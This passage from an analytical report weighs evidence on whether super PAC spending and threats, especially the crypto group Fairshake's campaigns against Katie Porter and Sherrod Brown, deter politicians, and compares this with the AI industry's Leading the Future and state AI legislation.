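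The two television studies reached different conclusions about how advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti found signs that it mainly changes which party's supporters turn out. If so, it might do little in a primary, where most voters support the same party. Sides and colleagues found that it mainly changes what voters think of the candidates, which it could also do in a primary. They studied more races, and also found that advertising for one office did not consistently help the same party's candidates for other offices, though it should have if it were bringing that party's supporters to the polls.

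Sides and colleagues left out primary advertising, so applying their results to a House primary takes some guesswork. They estimated that each extra vote costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. At $125 a vote, $2 million would gain 16,000 votes, enough to decide most House primaries. But a television station reaches a whole metropolitan area, and most of its viewers live outside the district, belong to the other party or don't vote in primaries. If an advertisement reaches only a tenth as many likely voters as it would in a race for governor, each vote costs $1,250 and $2 million gains only 1,600. Primary voters may be easier to persuade, which would lower the cost, and mail and targeted online advertisements can reduce the money wasted on other viewers.

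### States that lost their spending bans

Before 2010, some states banned corporations and unions from making independent expenditures in state elections. *Citizens United* made those bans unenforceable. Researchers could therefore compare changes in election results between states that lost a ban and states that had never had one. *The Impact of Citizens United* (2024) notes that other research has confirmed that independent spending increased after the bans fell.

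Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that the *Citizens United* ruling raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning a state house race by about four percentage points, and by ten or more in several states. A change in the chance of winning can be much larger than the change in vote share that produces it. Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton (2020), in *After Citizens United*, used a similar comparison that also covered *SpeechNow.org*, the ruling that allowed unlimited gifts to super PACs. They too found that Republicans won more often, which made legislatures more conservative.

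These studies measure the whole effect of letting outside groups spend freely, while the field experiments measure only the effect of a leaflet or a conversation. But the studies are more prone to confounding. Republicans did very well across the country in 2010, the first election after the rulings. If they would have gained more ground in the states with bans anyway, the comparison would overstate how much outside spending helped them.

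Both studies also focus on who won, so they could miss threats that influenced both candidates in a race, as in Chamon and Kaplan's model. Such an effect could show up in policy. *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, cites research that found a shift towards pro-business policies in states whose spending laws were struck down. Frightened legislators could have caused that shift, but so could newly elected Republicans.

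### Attacks from groups that voters do not know

A candidate who attacks an opponent risks looking nasty, but an outside group can make the attack for her. Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov compared the two approaches by showing 1,500 American adults an advertisement attacking a fictitious candidate for state office. Some learned that the candidate's opponent had sponsored it, and others that an independent group had. The advertisement hurt its target about equally in both cases, but according to Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012), attacks by unknown groups were more effective on balance.

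Dowling and Wichowsky (2015), in *Attacks without Consequence*, got similar results from three experiments in which people saw the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. A candidate benefited when her party made the attack for her, and benefited more when an outside group did. All of these were survey experiments, in which people watched an advertisement at a researcher's request and gave their opinions soon afterwards. The gap between sponsors is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the effect, which would probably shrink in a real campaign.

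Telling viewers who paid for an attack can weaken it. In an earlier experiment summarised by Election Law Blog, Dowling and Wichowsky showed people an attack by an unknown group and told some of them about its donors. Those people were more supportive of the candidate under attack. But Dowling and Wichowsky also warned, in a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, that revealing a group's ideological interests may not fully offset the benefit of having a group as sponsor.

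The names of Leading the Future's party arms, Think Big and American Mission, do not mention AI, so a voter who sees one of their advertisements would have to look up the donors or hear about them from someone else. A candidate under attack can respond by telling voters that AI investors are paying for the advertisements. This costs much less than matching the group's advertising, but it works only if voters hear the reply and dislike the donors. It also requires the candidate to talk about AI, which the industry group may have hoped to prevent.

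In races with more than two candidates, an attack can also help someone other than the attacker. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election. Negative campaigning gave a strong boost to the third main candidate, who was neither the attacker nor the target. This gives a candidate in a crowded primary a reason not to attack, since a rival may gain the votes. The risk doesn't matter to a super PAC that only wants to defeat one candidate as a warning to others, because it doesn't care which of her rivals wins.

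### Letters to 1,169 legislators

The nearest thing to an experiment on deterrence involved fact-checkers. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) studied 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact, which rates the accuracy of politicians' statements, had a local partner. They randomly divided the legislators into three groups in the months before the November 2012 election.

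One group of legislators received three letters, in August, September and October. Each letter reminded them that PolitiFact was operating in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, and enclosed two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire", one for each party. A second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. These letters controlled for the possibility that legislators would be more careful simply because they knew someone was watching. A third group received no letters.

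Legislators who received the warning were substantially less likely than the others to get a negative rating from PolitiFact or to have someone publicly question their accuracy. They also seem to have disliked the warning. Each letter came with a postcard to sign and return, and 21 percent of those who got the warning returned it, compared with 34 percent of those who got the neutral letter.

This experiment tested a threat to reputation, which worked even though it was never carried out against most of the legislators who received it. PolitiFact was already checking statements in all nine states, so the letters only drew attention to an existing risk. Publicity about a super PAC may likewise make legislators think about a risk they would otherwise have ignored.

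Nyhan and Reifler studied state legislators partly because they expected them to be easier to frighten than members of Congress. State legislators get little press coverage, so one bad story makes up a larger share of it, and they have less money for their own advertising. Both reasons also apply to threats from super PACs.

A threat to spend differs from these letters in several ways, though, and most of them make it weaker:

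- **What obedience costs.** A legislator can satisfy a fact-checker by being more careful, which costs her little. To satisfy an AI industry group, she may have to drop a bill that she believes in and that her voters like.
- **What carrying it out costs.** Fact-checkers rate statements as part of their ordinary work. A super PAC has to spend money that it could have used elsewhere, so legislators have more reason to suspect a bluff.
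- **How clear the rule is.** The letters explained exactly what would bring trouble. A legislator may not know whether sponsoring an AI bill, voting for one or merely praising one would provoke an industry group.
- **How she can respond.** A politician gains little by campaigning against a fact-checker who has caught her in a falsehood. She may gain donations and publicity by campaigning against a group of technology investors.

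On the other hand, a super PAC can do much more harm than a bad rating. It can repeat an accusation thousands of times in the weeks before an election, while a fact-check may reach few voters unless an opponent advertises it. The experiment gives good reason to think that state legislators respond to warnings, but it is not a basis for estimating how many would give up an AI bill.

### Fear of advertising that would not have worked

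None of these researchers randomised a super PAC's threat. One could adapt the letter experiment by telling a random half of a state's legislators what an industry group had spent against a colleague, then counting the AI bills each half sponsored. The difference might understate the threat's effect, because many legislators in the other half would already know about the spending.

Studies of real advertising are limited in a different way, because they leave out candidates who gave in before the group spent anything. The races with heavy spending may be those where the candidate was unusually stubborn or confident of winning. Good estimates of how advertising affected those candidates would not show how many others had kept quiet about AI regulation.

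Candidates may also fear spending that would not have hurt them. They cannot run an experiment in their own race, and much of their advice comes from consultants. Kalla and Broockman point out that consultants profit from campaign spending and argue that its effects are large. A candidate who loses may never hold office again, so even a small added risk can seem too much. If she gives in, she never learns whether the attack would have worked. Politicians are more likely to judge the danger from a few famous defeats than from studies of county borders. A defeat with other causes can frighten them just as much if people blame it on the money.

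## The crypto industry's record: Fairshake from 2023 to 2026

Much of the fear of industry super PACs comes from two Senate races in 2024. Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman, lost a primary in California after Fairshake spent about $10 million against her. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, lost his seat after Fairshake spent about $40 million to help his opponent. These were Fairshake's best-known victories when Leading the Future's founders spoke of repeating its success. It is far from clear that Fairshake's money caused either defeat, and in 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won.

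### Donors and committees

The industry first spent heavily on elections in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, gave over $40 million. FTX then collapsed, and he went to prison for fraud. By mid-2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, was suing Coinbase, another large exchange, and Ripple, a payments company, so both had a great deal to gain from friendlier laws. The regulator wanted nearly $2 billion in penalties from Ripple alone, according to *Cryptobros United*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2024).

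Fairshake registered with the FEC in March 2023. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, which draws on FEC filings, lists contributions for the 2024 elections of $46.5 million from Coinbase and its executives, $45 million from Ripple, $44 million from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and $15 million from the trading firm Jump Crypto. Together they provided over 90% of its money. The network had one arm for each party, as Leading the Future later did. Defend American Jobs supported Republicans, and Protect Progress supported Democrats. Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, also spoke for the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a nonprofit that ran advertisements against crypto's critics and did not name its donors.

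Press reports disagreed about how much the network had raised. Washington Examiner's *Crypto-backed super PACs make major fundraising splash in 2024 Senate elections* put the total close to $240 million, while *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (Claypool, 2024) put it at $203 million. Both figures probably double-count transfers between the network's committees. For example, Follow the Crypto's *Defend American Jobs* lists $59.1 million, of which $54.6 million came from Fairshake. Molly White, who runs that tracker, cut her own estimate by $16 million after finding that she had made this mistake.

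The network made $133 million in independent expenditures, according to final figures from the FEC (2025): $40.7 million by Fairshake, $57.8 million by Defend American Jobs and $34.5 million by Protect Progress. Fairshake also had $64.2 million left at the end of 2024, according to the FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Cash on Hand* (2025), but Coinbase had given it $23 million on 20 December, after the election. Excluding that gift, the spending and remaining cash add up to $174 million, so the network raised at least that much for the 2024 races. Follow the Crypto gives a similar total of just over $175 million for all crypto committees.

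### The attack on Katie Porter

California puts Senate candidates of all parties into one primary, and the top two advance to the November election. In February 2024, a few weeks before the primary, Fairshake began running television and online advertisements against Porter. They accused her of taking money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies, and did not mention crypto. Porter had criticised the energy used in crypto mining but was not one of the industry's leading critics, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter*. According to a report cited in FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*, the network saw her as a potential ally of Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator who was the industry's most prominent opponent in Congress.

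Porter came third. When she complained that billionaires had spent millions to "rig" the election, Vlasto replied, "Thank you, Katie Porter, for giving Fairshake credit for your loss." Porter had already lost, so Fairshake had reason to gloat only if it also wanted to frighten other politicians.

A former Coinbase employee told Charles Duhigg of *The New Yorker* that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining how crypto works. "It's about hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection," the employee said, in a passage that Axios quoted in *Silicon Valley's political muscles*. Coinbase's former chief technology officer, Balaji Srinivasan, wrote publicly that "attacking crypto means risking your seat."

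The choice of Porter as a target made it harder for other politicians to know what to avoid. If a group punishes someone for a speech or a vote, others can stay safe by not doing the same. Porter had done so little to offend the industry that other politicians might have concluded they should avoid even looking like future critics. This could frighten more people, but it also gave them less reason to believe that changing position would protect them. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group backed by Coinbase, later made the industry's demands clearer by grading politicians from A to F.

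### Ohio in 2024

In March 2024 Vlasto said Fairshake would spend on the Senate races in Ohio and Montana but had not decided which side to support. Brown and Jon Tester, both Democrats sceptical of crypto, held the seats. Claypool described the network's reserves as an unspecified threat to both senators. Tester then voted for legislation the industry wanted. By late August the network had announced no plans for Montana, but it had promised $12 million to support Bernie Moreno, Brown's Republican opponent.

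It ended up spending over three times as much, $40.1 million, all of it on advertising in support of Moreno, according to Follow the Crypto's *Ohio Senate election*. Sludge's *The Crypto Industry Could Decide the Fate of the Senate* (2024) reports that the network spent nearly all of it within about a month, starting in mid-August. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the advertisements mentioned neither crypto nor Brown, and that one promoted Moreno's support for Donald Trump's economic plans.

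Fairshake also spent about $10 million each on two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who had voted for a crypto bill in the House. Both won. Republicans called the spending a betrayal. Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, broke with the network over its support for Moreno but later gave to Leading the Future's Democratic arm.

After Moreno won, Fairshake took credit for removing Brown from the Senate. Tim Scott, the Republican who succeeded Brown as Banking Committee chairman, told a crypto conference that the industry had "literally" put Moreno in office.

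### Whether Porter and Brown would have lost anyway

Porter received about 15 percent of the vote and finished about 1.2 million votes behind second place. The two candidates who advanced, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey, each received nearly 32 percent. At Sides and colleagues' estimate of $200 per extra vote in a Senate general election, Fairshake's $10 million would have moved about 50,000 votes. Advertising may work better in a primary, but Fairshake's ads would have had to be over ten times as effective to keep Porter out of the top two, even if every vote she lost had gone to Garvey. Schiff's advertising probably hurt Porter more by presenting Garvey as his main rival, which raised Garvey's profile among Republicans.

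The same calculation gives a different answer in Ohio, where $40 million at $200 a vote would gain 200,000 votes, close to Moreno's winning margin of about 206,000. Schwartz (2024) reported a March poll that showed Brown slightly ahead, so the seat was winnable.

But $200 is an average across many races, and Ohio's was one of the most expensive Senate races ever. Extra advertising has less effect when viewers have already seen hundreds of ads from both sides, and super PACs pay more for airtime as demand rises. Trump also won Ohio by 11.2 points, and Democrats lost every 2024 Senate race in states he won by more than ten. Tester, whom Fairshake did not spend against, lost by about seven points in Montana, which is more Republican than Ohio. Without Fairshake's spending, Brown would probably still have lost, but by less.

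Fairshake therefore may have changed the result in Ohio but almost certainly did not in California. The attack on Porter still worked as a warning if other politicians believed the money had beaten her, and Porter encouraged that belief.

### Races shared with AIPAC

The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobbying group, was partly responsible for some of Fairshake's other victories. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, found that AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees also put money into 61 of the 65 congressional races in which Fairshake's network spent.

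That number is less suspicious than it sounds. AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates in 2024, when about 470 seats in Congress were up for election. If each endorsement was in a different race, a group that picked 65 races at random would share about 50 of them with AIPAC. A group that preferred likely winners, as AIPAC did, would share more.

The size and timing of the spending are better evidence. AIPAC's super PAC began spending against Jamaal Bowman, a Democratic congressman from New York, on 13 May 2024 and put in $9.9 million. Fairshake began a month later and spent $2.1 million. Against Cori Bush of Missouri, AIPAC's super PAC spent $5.2 million from late May, and Fairshake added $1.4 million from late July. Bowman and Bush both lost their primaries. Because AIPAC's super PAC started earlier and spent more than three times as much in each race, it is hard to infer from these defeats what Fairshake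 could do alone.

Two people with direct knowledge of Fairshake's internal discussions told Mueller that the group took cues from AIPAC. One said it had entered some races largely for the headlines, knowing the result "might be a sure thing." A Fairshake spokesperson rejected this account and said anyone giving it had not been in the room. The network has said it chooses races solely by whether a candidate would help pass laws the industry wants.

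AIPAC's spending explains much less about the most famous races. The group did not spend against Brown, who had received over $1.2 million from pro-Israel groups during his career. It also did not spend against Porter, although it gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting Schiff. In close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington, Fairshake spent more than AIPAC and began earlier.

### How to win nine races in ten

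Fairshake claimed a success rate of 91 percent in 2024. A group that chooses its own races can easily achieve a high rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. These gifts also please the winners, who may remember them when they vote on crypto.

The group must also avoid critics it cannot defeat. In 2024, Warren faced John Deaton, a Republican crypto enthusiast, and Ripple gave $1 million to a separate super PAC that supported him. Fairshake and its arms largely stayed out of the race, which Deaton lost by nearly 20 points. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, suggests that they considered the race unwinnable and wanted to protect their reputation for success. The network therefore largely spared the industry's most prominent opponent, yet spent $10 million against a candidate who had barely taken a position. This suggests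 that critics with secure seats have little to fear, though that may not reassure politicians in close races or crowded primaries.

Fairshake lost some races in 2024. It spent $4 million supporting Dan Helmer, who lost the Democratic primary for Virginia's 10th House district. Few people outside Virginia heard about his defeat, so it probably did little damage to the network's reputation.

### Brown's return in 2026

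Fairshake and its arms had over $193 million at the start of 2026, nearly $60 million more than they had spent in the entire previous election, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). Brown was running in a special election for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president. His opponent was Jon Husted, the Republican Ohio's governor had appointed to the seat.

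Brown now sounded much friendlier to crypto. His campaign said he recognised it as part of the American economy and would keep an open mind. This seemed to help for a while. Axios' *GOP to crypto*, published in May, described Republican anger that Fairshake had not yet said whether it would oppose him. Some Republicans suspected that the industry was preparing for a Democratic majority. Husted still criticised Brown, calling him the "single roadblock" to modernising the financial system in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*.

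Fairshake's Republican arm spent $36.9 million supporting Husted and $19.7 million attacking Brown, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. Spending by other crypto groups brought the total to about $64 million. Brown still won, and led by 48.5 to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the vote counted, according to *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026).

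Fairshake's spokesman instead emphasised that the network had supported the winning side in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated competitive races from those in which Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite.

| Count | Races | Won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake: all races | 93 | 86 | 92% |
| White: favourites | 74 | 74 | 100% |
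| White: competitive races | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| White: all races | 92 | 84 | 91% |

The two overall counts differ by one race and two wins, and White does not explain why. The difference may come from races that had no declared winner when she wrote, from a candidate who withdrew after winning a primary, or from different ways of counting a candidate who ran in both a primary and a general election.

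The more important difference is between favourites and competitive races. Suppose a group supports 74 candidates who are certain to win and picks a side in 18 other races by tossing a coin. On average it will win 83 of 92 races, or 90 percent, without influencing any of them. Fairshake's success rate of 92 percent is therefore almost no evidence that its money worked. The money may still have helped, because some of the 18 candidates were probably underdogs who would have done worse without it.

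The result looks much worse measured in dollars. About half of the network's $154.5 million supported the losing side, and most of that half was spent in Ohio. Fairshake won only one of the four competitive general elections it entered, in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn. Its three losing candidates were all Republicans.

### Allowing for the national swing

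Republicans had a bad year in 2026, and Democrats regained control of the Senate. Before the election, David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson that the biggest factor in Ohio was the collapse in Trump's popularity. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election*, emphasised Brown's campaign on the cost of living.

Brown lost by under four points in 2024 and won by about two in 2026, a swing of between five and six points. If Democrats gained more than that in similar states, the crypto industry's spending may have reduced his margin by a few points without defeating him. But the advantages of incumbency had also shifted from Brown to Husted, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the spending.

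The national mood also helped Fairshake in 2024, when it spent its largest sum on a Republican in a state that Trump won easily. Attributing Brown's defeat that year to the money but his 2026 victory to the mood would be inconsistent. The simplest explanation for both results is that the mood mattered more than Fairshake's spending.

Primaries are a fairer test, because a swing between the parties does not help one Democrat against another. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, and $30.8 million of it supported winners, including the Democrats Christian Menefee in Texas and Adrian Boafo in Maryland. But they also spent $10.3 million opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois, about as much as Fairshake had spent against Porter, and she won. La Shawn Ford won an Illinois House primary and Oliver Gilbert won one in Florida,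 despite more than $2 million spent against each of them. These races matter more than Ohio to most politicians who might criticise an industry, since many of them hold safe seats and can lose only in a primary.

### Whether a threat survives a visible failure

White argues that much of the network's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, which the 2026 results have reduced. One crypto advocate told Mueller in 2025 that the industry was trying to create a mystique: "You should never dare cross them, because it's the end of you." That warning no longer fits Brown, whose return the Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called a major setback, according to EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026).

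But Fairshake can still deter candidates even if it no longer seems unbeatable. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store loses its reputation for toughness by declining to fight. Fairshake spent more in Ohio than it had two years earlier, which should remove any doubt that it will spend heavily on a single race. Politicians now have more reason to doubt that the spending will beat them, but a candidate in 2028 cannot count on another national swing, and Fairshake still had $67.4 million in late November 2026. Even a candidate who expects to win might reasonably prefer to avoid $64 million of hostile advertising.

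Brown's friendlier tone suggests that the threat had some effect even on the candidate who beat it. He had been the industry's most powerful opponent in the Senate, but in 2026 he ran promising to keep an open mind. He may have changed his opinion, or wanted to talk about the cost of living instead, but a candidate afraid of Fairshake would probably have behaved in much the same way.

Fairshake then attacked him anyway. This may have weakened its threat more than losing did, because softening his position had not protected Brown. Chris Pappas, a Democratic congressman running for the Senate in New Hampshire, is a more encouraging example for politicians thinking of giving in. He had voted against two crypto bills in 2024, and Stand With Crypto raised his grade from F to A within eight months in 2025. By May 2026 Republicans were complaining that Fairshake had not attacked him. A politician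 could conclude from these two cases that the industry forgives minor critics but not leading ones. Politicians who wrote major AI laws would then gain little by retreating, while legislators who had only voted for those laws might gain a good deal.

The threat also depends on donors who are willing to keep paying to defeat candidates. Fairshake had begun to lose some of them before the election. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who run the exchange Gemini and gave Fairshake about $5 million for 2024, put over $21 million into a separate group that supports only pro-Trump candidates. The exchange Kraken did the same with $1 million. They were unhappy that Fairshake supported Democrats as well as Republicans, but the possibility of that support gave Democrats a reason to cooperate.

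### How AI differs from crypto

Leading the Future copied much of Fairshake's method, but the conditions that made this method effective for crypto are less favourable for AI.

Crypto mattered little to most voters. Claypool cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only about 7 percent of Americans had held or used it in 2023. A politician who dropped her criticism of crypto lost almost no votes. In the earlier worked example, this means c was close to zero, so even a weak threat could change her position. AI affects far more people, through their jobs, their children's schooling and the data centres built near their homes. Since most Americans want AI regulated, a candidate who publicly abandoned regulation could lose votes. The comparison with crypto is closest for politicians who would not have made AI a major issue anyway.

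When voters care more about an issue, a candidate can also more easily turn an attack against the industry that paid for it. Porter could complain about billionaires, but few Californians chose a senator because of crypto.

Crypto donors disagreed about which party to support but wanted broadly the same laws, whereas AI companies disagree about the laws themselves. White reported that by the last weeks of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th House district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $6.3 million against Alex Bores, while a super PAC in the Public First network, backed by Anthropic, had spent about $3.5 million supporting him. A politician who favours AI regulation can therefore look for help from within the industry, but no large crypto company offered to defend crypto's critics in that way.

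Those critics also had no wealthy organisation of their own. Groups such as Public Citizen published reports about Fairshake, and the Democratic Party's super PACs spent heavily in Ohio because they needed the seat. But party money usually goes to contested races in November and rarely to Democrats under attack in a primary, where Porter, Bowman and Bush all lost. Public First can spend in primaries, and it can promise in advance to help candidates because of their position on AI. How much that promise matters depends on whether candidates believe the help will reach them in time.

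## Votes in legislatures: did lawmakers yield on crypto and on AI?

If a super PAC's threats work, some lawmakers should vote differently because of them. The record is clearer on crypto because Congress voted on similar bills before and after Sherrod Brown's defeat in November 2024. On AI, Congress has mostly argued about whether to override the states, while governors and state legislators have made most of the important decisions.

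### The House on crypto

In May 2024 the House passed FIT21, a bill to set rules for crypto markets. On a single day in July 2025 it passed both the CLARITY Act, a successor to FIT21, and the GENIUS Act, which covers stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar). The vote counts below come from the House Republican Cloakroom's official floor summaries, *Wednesday, May 22nd, 2024* and *Thursday, July 17th, 2025*.

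| Bill | Date | Democrats for and against | Share of Democrats in favour | Republicans for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21 | May 2024 | 71–133 | 35% | 208–3 |
| CLARITY | July 2025 | 78–134 | 37% | 216–0 |
| GENIUS | July 2025 | 102–110 | 48% | 206–12 |

House Democrats cast 71 votes for FIT21 and, after Brown's defeat, 78 for CLARITY, an increase of only two percentage points in their support for this kind of bill. Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argue that something changed among House Democrats in 2025. They describe the 78 votes as more than double the expected number, even though they consider FIT21 the closest earlier bill.

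Fear could still have played a part. FIT21 came to a vote after Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter, so the 71 may include some Democrats who were already nervous. In 2024 most House Democrats also followed a sceptical Democratic administration. Its departure made a yes vote easier in 2025, but Donald Trump wanted the 2025 bills and their success could enrich his family, which made a yes vote harder.

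The two votes in July 2025 are easier to compare because the same Democrats faced the same super PAC, Fairshake, which had over $141 million in reserve. Of those Democrats, 24 more voted for GENIUS than for CLARITY. A general fear of Fairshake cannot explain that gap, so many members evidently cared what was in the bills.

### The Senate on crypto

In May 2025 a group of Senate Democrats who had supported the GENIUS Act blocked it, and Fortune (2025) reported that this forced new negotiations with Republicans and the White House. Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin voted no, although Fairshake had spent $10 million helping each of them the year before. After what Senator Angela Alsobrooks called "many, many changes", the Senate passed the bill in June by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes landmark cryptocurrency bill with Democratic help*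 (2025).

A retiring senator has nothing to fear from a super PAC, so if fear moved votes, retiring Democrats should have supported the bill less than those about to face voters. The table sorts the senators in White's record of the vote by when their terms ended. It includes the two independents who caucus with the Democrats and leaves out one Democrat who did not vote.

| Senators | For GENIUS | Against GENIUS |
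|---|---|---|
| Term ended after 2026 election, retiring | 0 | 4 |
| Term ended after 2026 election, not retiring | 5 | 4 |
| Later election | 13 | 20 |

All four retiring senators voted no, which is consistent with lawmakers yielding to a threat but is weak evidence of it. If the 18 yes votes had been distributed randomly among the 46 senators, there would have been about a one in eight chance of all four voting no. Retiring senators also don't need campaign donations, so those who voted yes may have been hoping for help rather than fearing an attack.

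The CLARITY Act was a harder test because the Senate voted on it seven weeks before the 2026 midterms. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) says the bill would have split oversight of crypto between two federal regulators, with most of it going to the much smaller one, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In May, Gallego and Alsobrooks had joined every Republican on the Banking Committee in approving it 15 to 9, according to Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY Act in 15-9 Vote*.

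On 15 September the Clarity Act got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*). Every Democrat who voted opposed it, along with four Republicans. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, notes that one of the four, Thom Tillis, switched to no for procedural reasons, a common way to keep open the option of another vote.

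By then the industry had spent $206 million on the midterms and regularly threatened Democrats with a repeat of Ohio. Jon Ossoff, who was defending a competitive seat in Georgia and had voted for GENIUS, still voted no. So did Gallego. Davis-Diver suggests senators had realised most of the threats were empty, because crypto groups usually back candidates who are going to win anyway.

The vote shows that the threat was not enough to win over even friendly Democrats, but they had other reasons to vote no. Trump's crypto ventures had turned many Democratic voters against the industry. In the earlier worked example, this raises c, the cost of adopting the group's position, so a threat that once worked may no longer be large enough. Banks also had an interest, and Susan Collins, a Republican in a close race in Maine, was among those who worried about lending by community banks.

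Some of the Democrats may also have been bargaining, as they had over GENIUS. If so, they had not succeeded by 22 October, when EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) described the bill as awaiting further action. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in a Senate with a Democratic majority.

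### What $100,000 buys in a regression

Ferguson and colleagues tried to measure how closely crypto money was linked to the House votes of July 2025. They studied the 212 Democrats who voted. For each, they added up donations from crypto interests and super PAC spending in the member's favour from the 2022 elections to the end of July 2025, then subtracted super PAC spending against the member.

They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) when the others stay the same. Besides money, the model includes two measures of a member's ideology, the share of households in the district with incomes above $200,000, and the share of residents who are Hispanic. The team also tested members' ages, margins of victory, the presidential vote in their districts and differences between states, but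 none of these helped explain the votes.

Each extra $1,000 from crypto interests went with 0.2 percent higher odds of voting for GENIUS. For $100,000 this compounds to

1.002^100 ≈ 1.22

or about 22 percent higher odds. A member with an even chance of voting yes starts with odds of 1. Odds of 1.22 correspond to a chance of 1.22 ÷ 2.22, or about 55 percent. For CLARITY the estimate was half as large, which would move an even chance to between 52 and 53 percent, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

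Over half of members received less than $10,000, which by the same calculation would shift a 50% chance by at most half a percentage point. About a fifth received $100,000 or more, and the implied effect is large for the few who received several hundred thousand.

Ideology mattered much more than crypto money. On the main ideological scale, which runs from about −1 on the left to 1 on the right, a Democrat who stood 0.1 further to the right had about 2.7 times the odds of voting for GENIUS. By these estimates, roughly $500,000 of crypto money would make the same difference.

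### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

Donors prefer lawmakers who already agree with them. The Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* (2025) found that the bills' own sponsors were among the main recipients of corporate crypto money in 2025. French Hill, the Republican who introduced CLARITY, had received $180,500, and Ritchie Torres, a Democratic co-sponsor, $116,500. Torres would have voted for a bill he co-sponsored without the donations. The ideology scores only partly correct for this, because two Democrats with similar records on taxes and health care can disagree about crypto. The link between money and votes will therefore overstate the money's effect.

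Threats distort the estimate in the other direction because, as in Chamon and Kaplan's model, a successful threat can change a politician's vote without any payment appearing in the records.

Comparing contributions with votes can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 members vote on a bill. Ten are old allies of the industry, who receive $200,000 each and vote yes. The other ninety receive nothing. Forty of them dislike the bill but vote yes because they fear a super PAC, and fifty vote no. A researcher would find a strong link between money and votes, because all of the paid members voted yes, compared with 44 percent of the unpaid ones. Yet the payments changed no votes. Fear of the super PAC changed forty, and it made the link look weaker because those members voted yes without receiving money.

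The study could not have detected much fear of crypto super PACs, because only one member of its sample, Andrea Salinas of Oregon, had ever faced attack ads from one. Those ads ran in 2022 and came from a group tied to FTX. Porter, Bowman and Bush had lost their races and were no longer in the House to vote.

Ferguson and colleagues found that members who had won narrowly were no more likely to vote yes, as they should have been if members feared attack advertising. This is weak evidence against a threat in general elections, but it doesn't show whether members in safe seats feared a primary.

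The same researchers had a better design in an earlier study of banking regulation. They followed Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank reforms after the 2008 financial crisis and looked at which of them later voted to weaken the law. Each extra $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of switching. Because all these members had initially voted for the reforms, the result is less likely to reflect donations to existing allies of the banks. The researchers acknowledge that the crypto study lacks this advantage and that factors they did not examine may have influenced the votes. Neither design can identify members who switched out of fear but received no money.

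### Congress and the state AI laws

The votes and decisions on AI fall on both sides of Leading the Future's launch in late August 2025.

| Date | Decision | Launch | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Before | Lobbying by AI companies and investors |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Before | Lobbying on both sides |
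| July 2025 | US Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws | Before | Governors, attorneys general, child safety groups |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | After | Lobbying, the governor's expert group, Anthropic's support |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves preemption out of its defence bill | After | Republican governors, most Democrats |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs a weaker RAISE Act | After | Lobbying, the White House, California's example |
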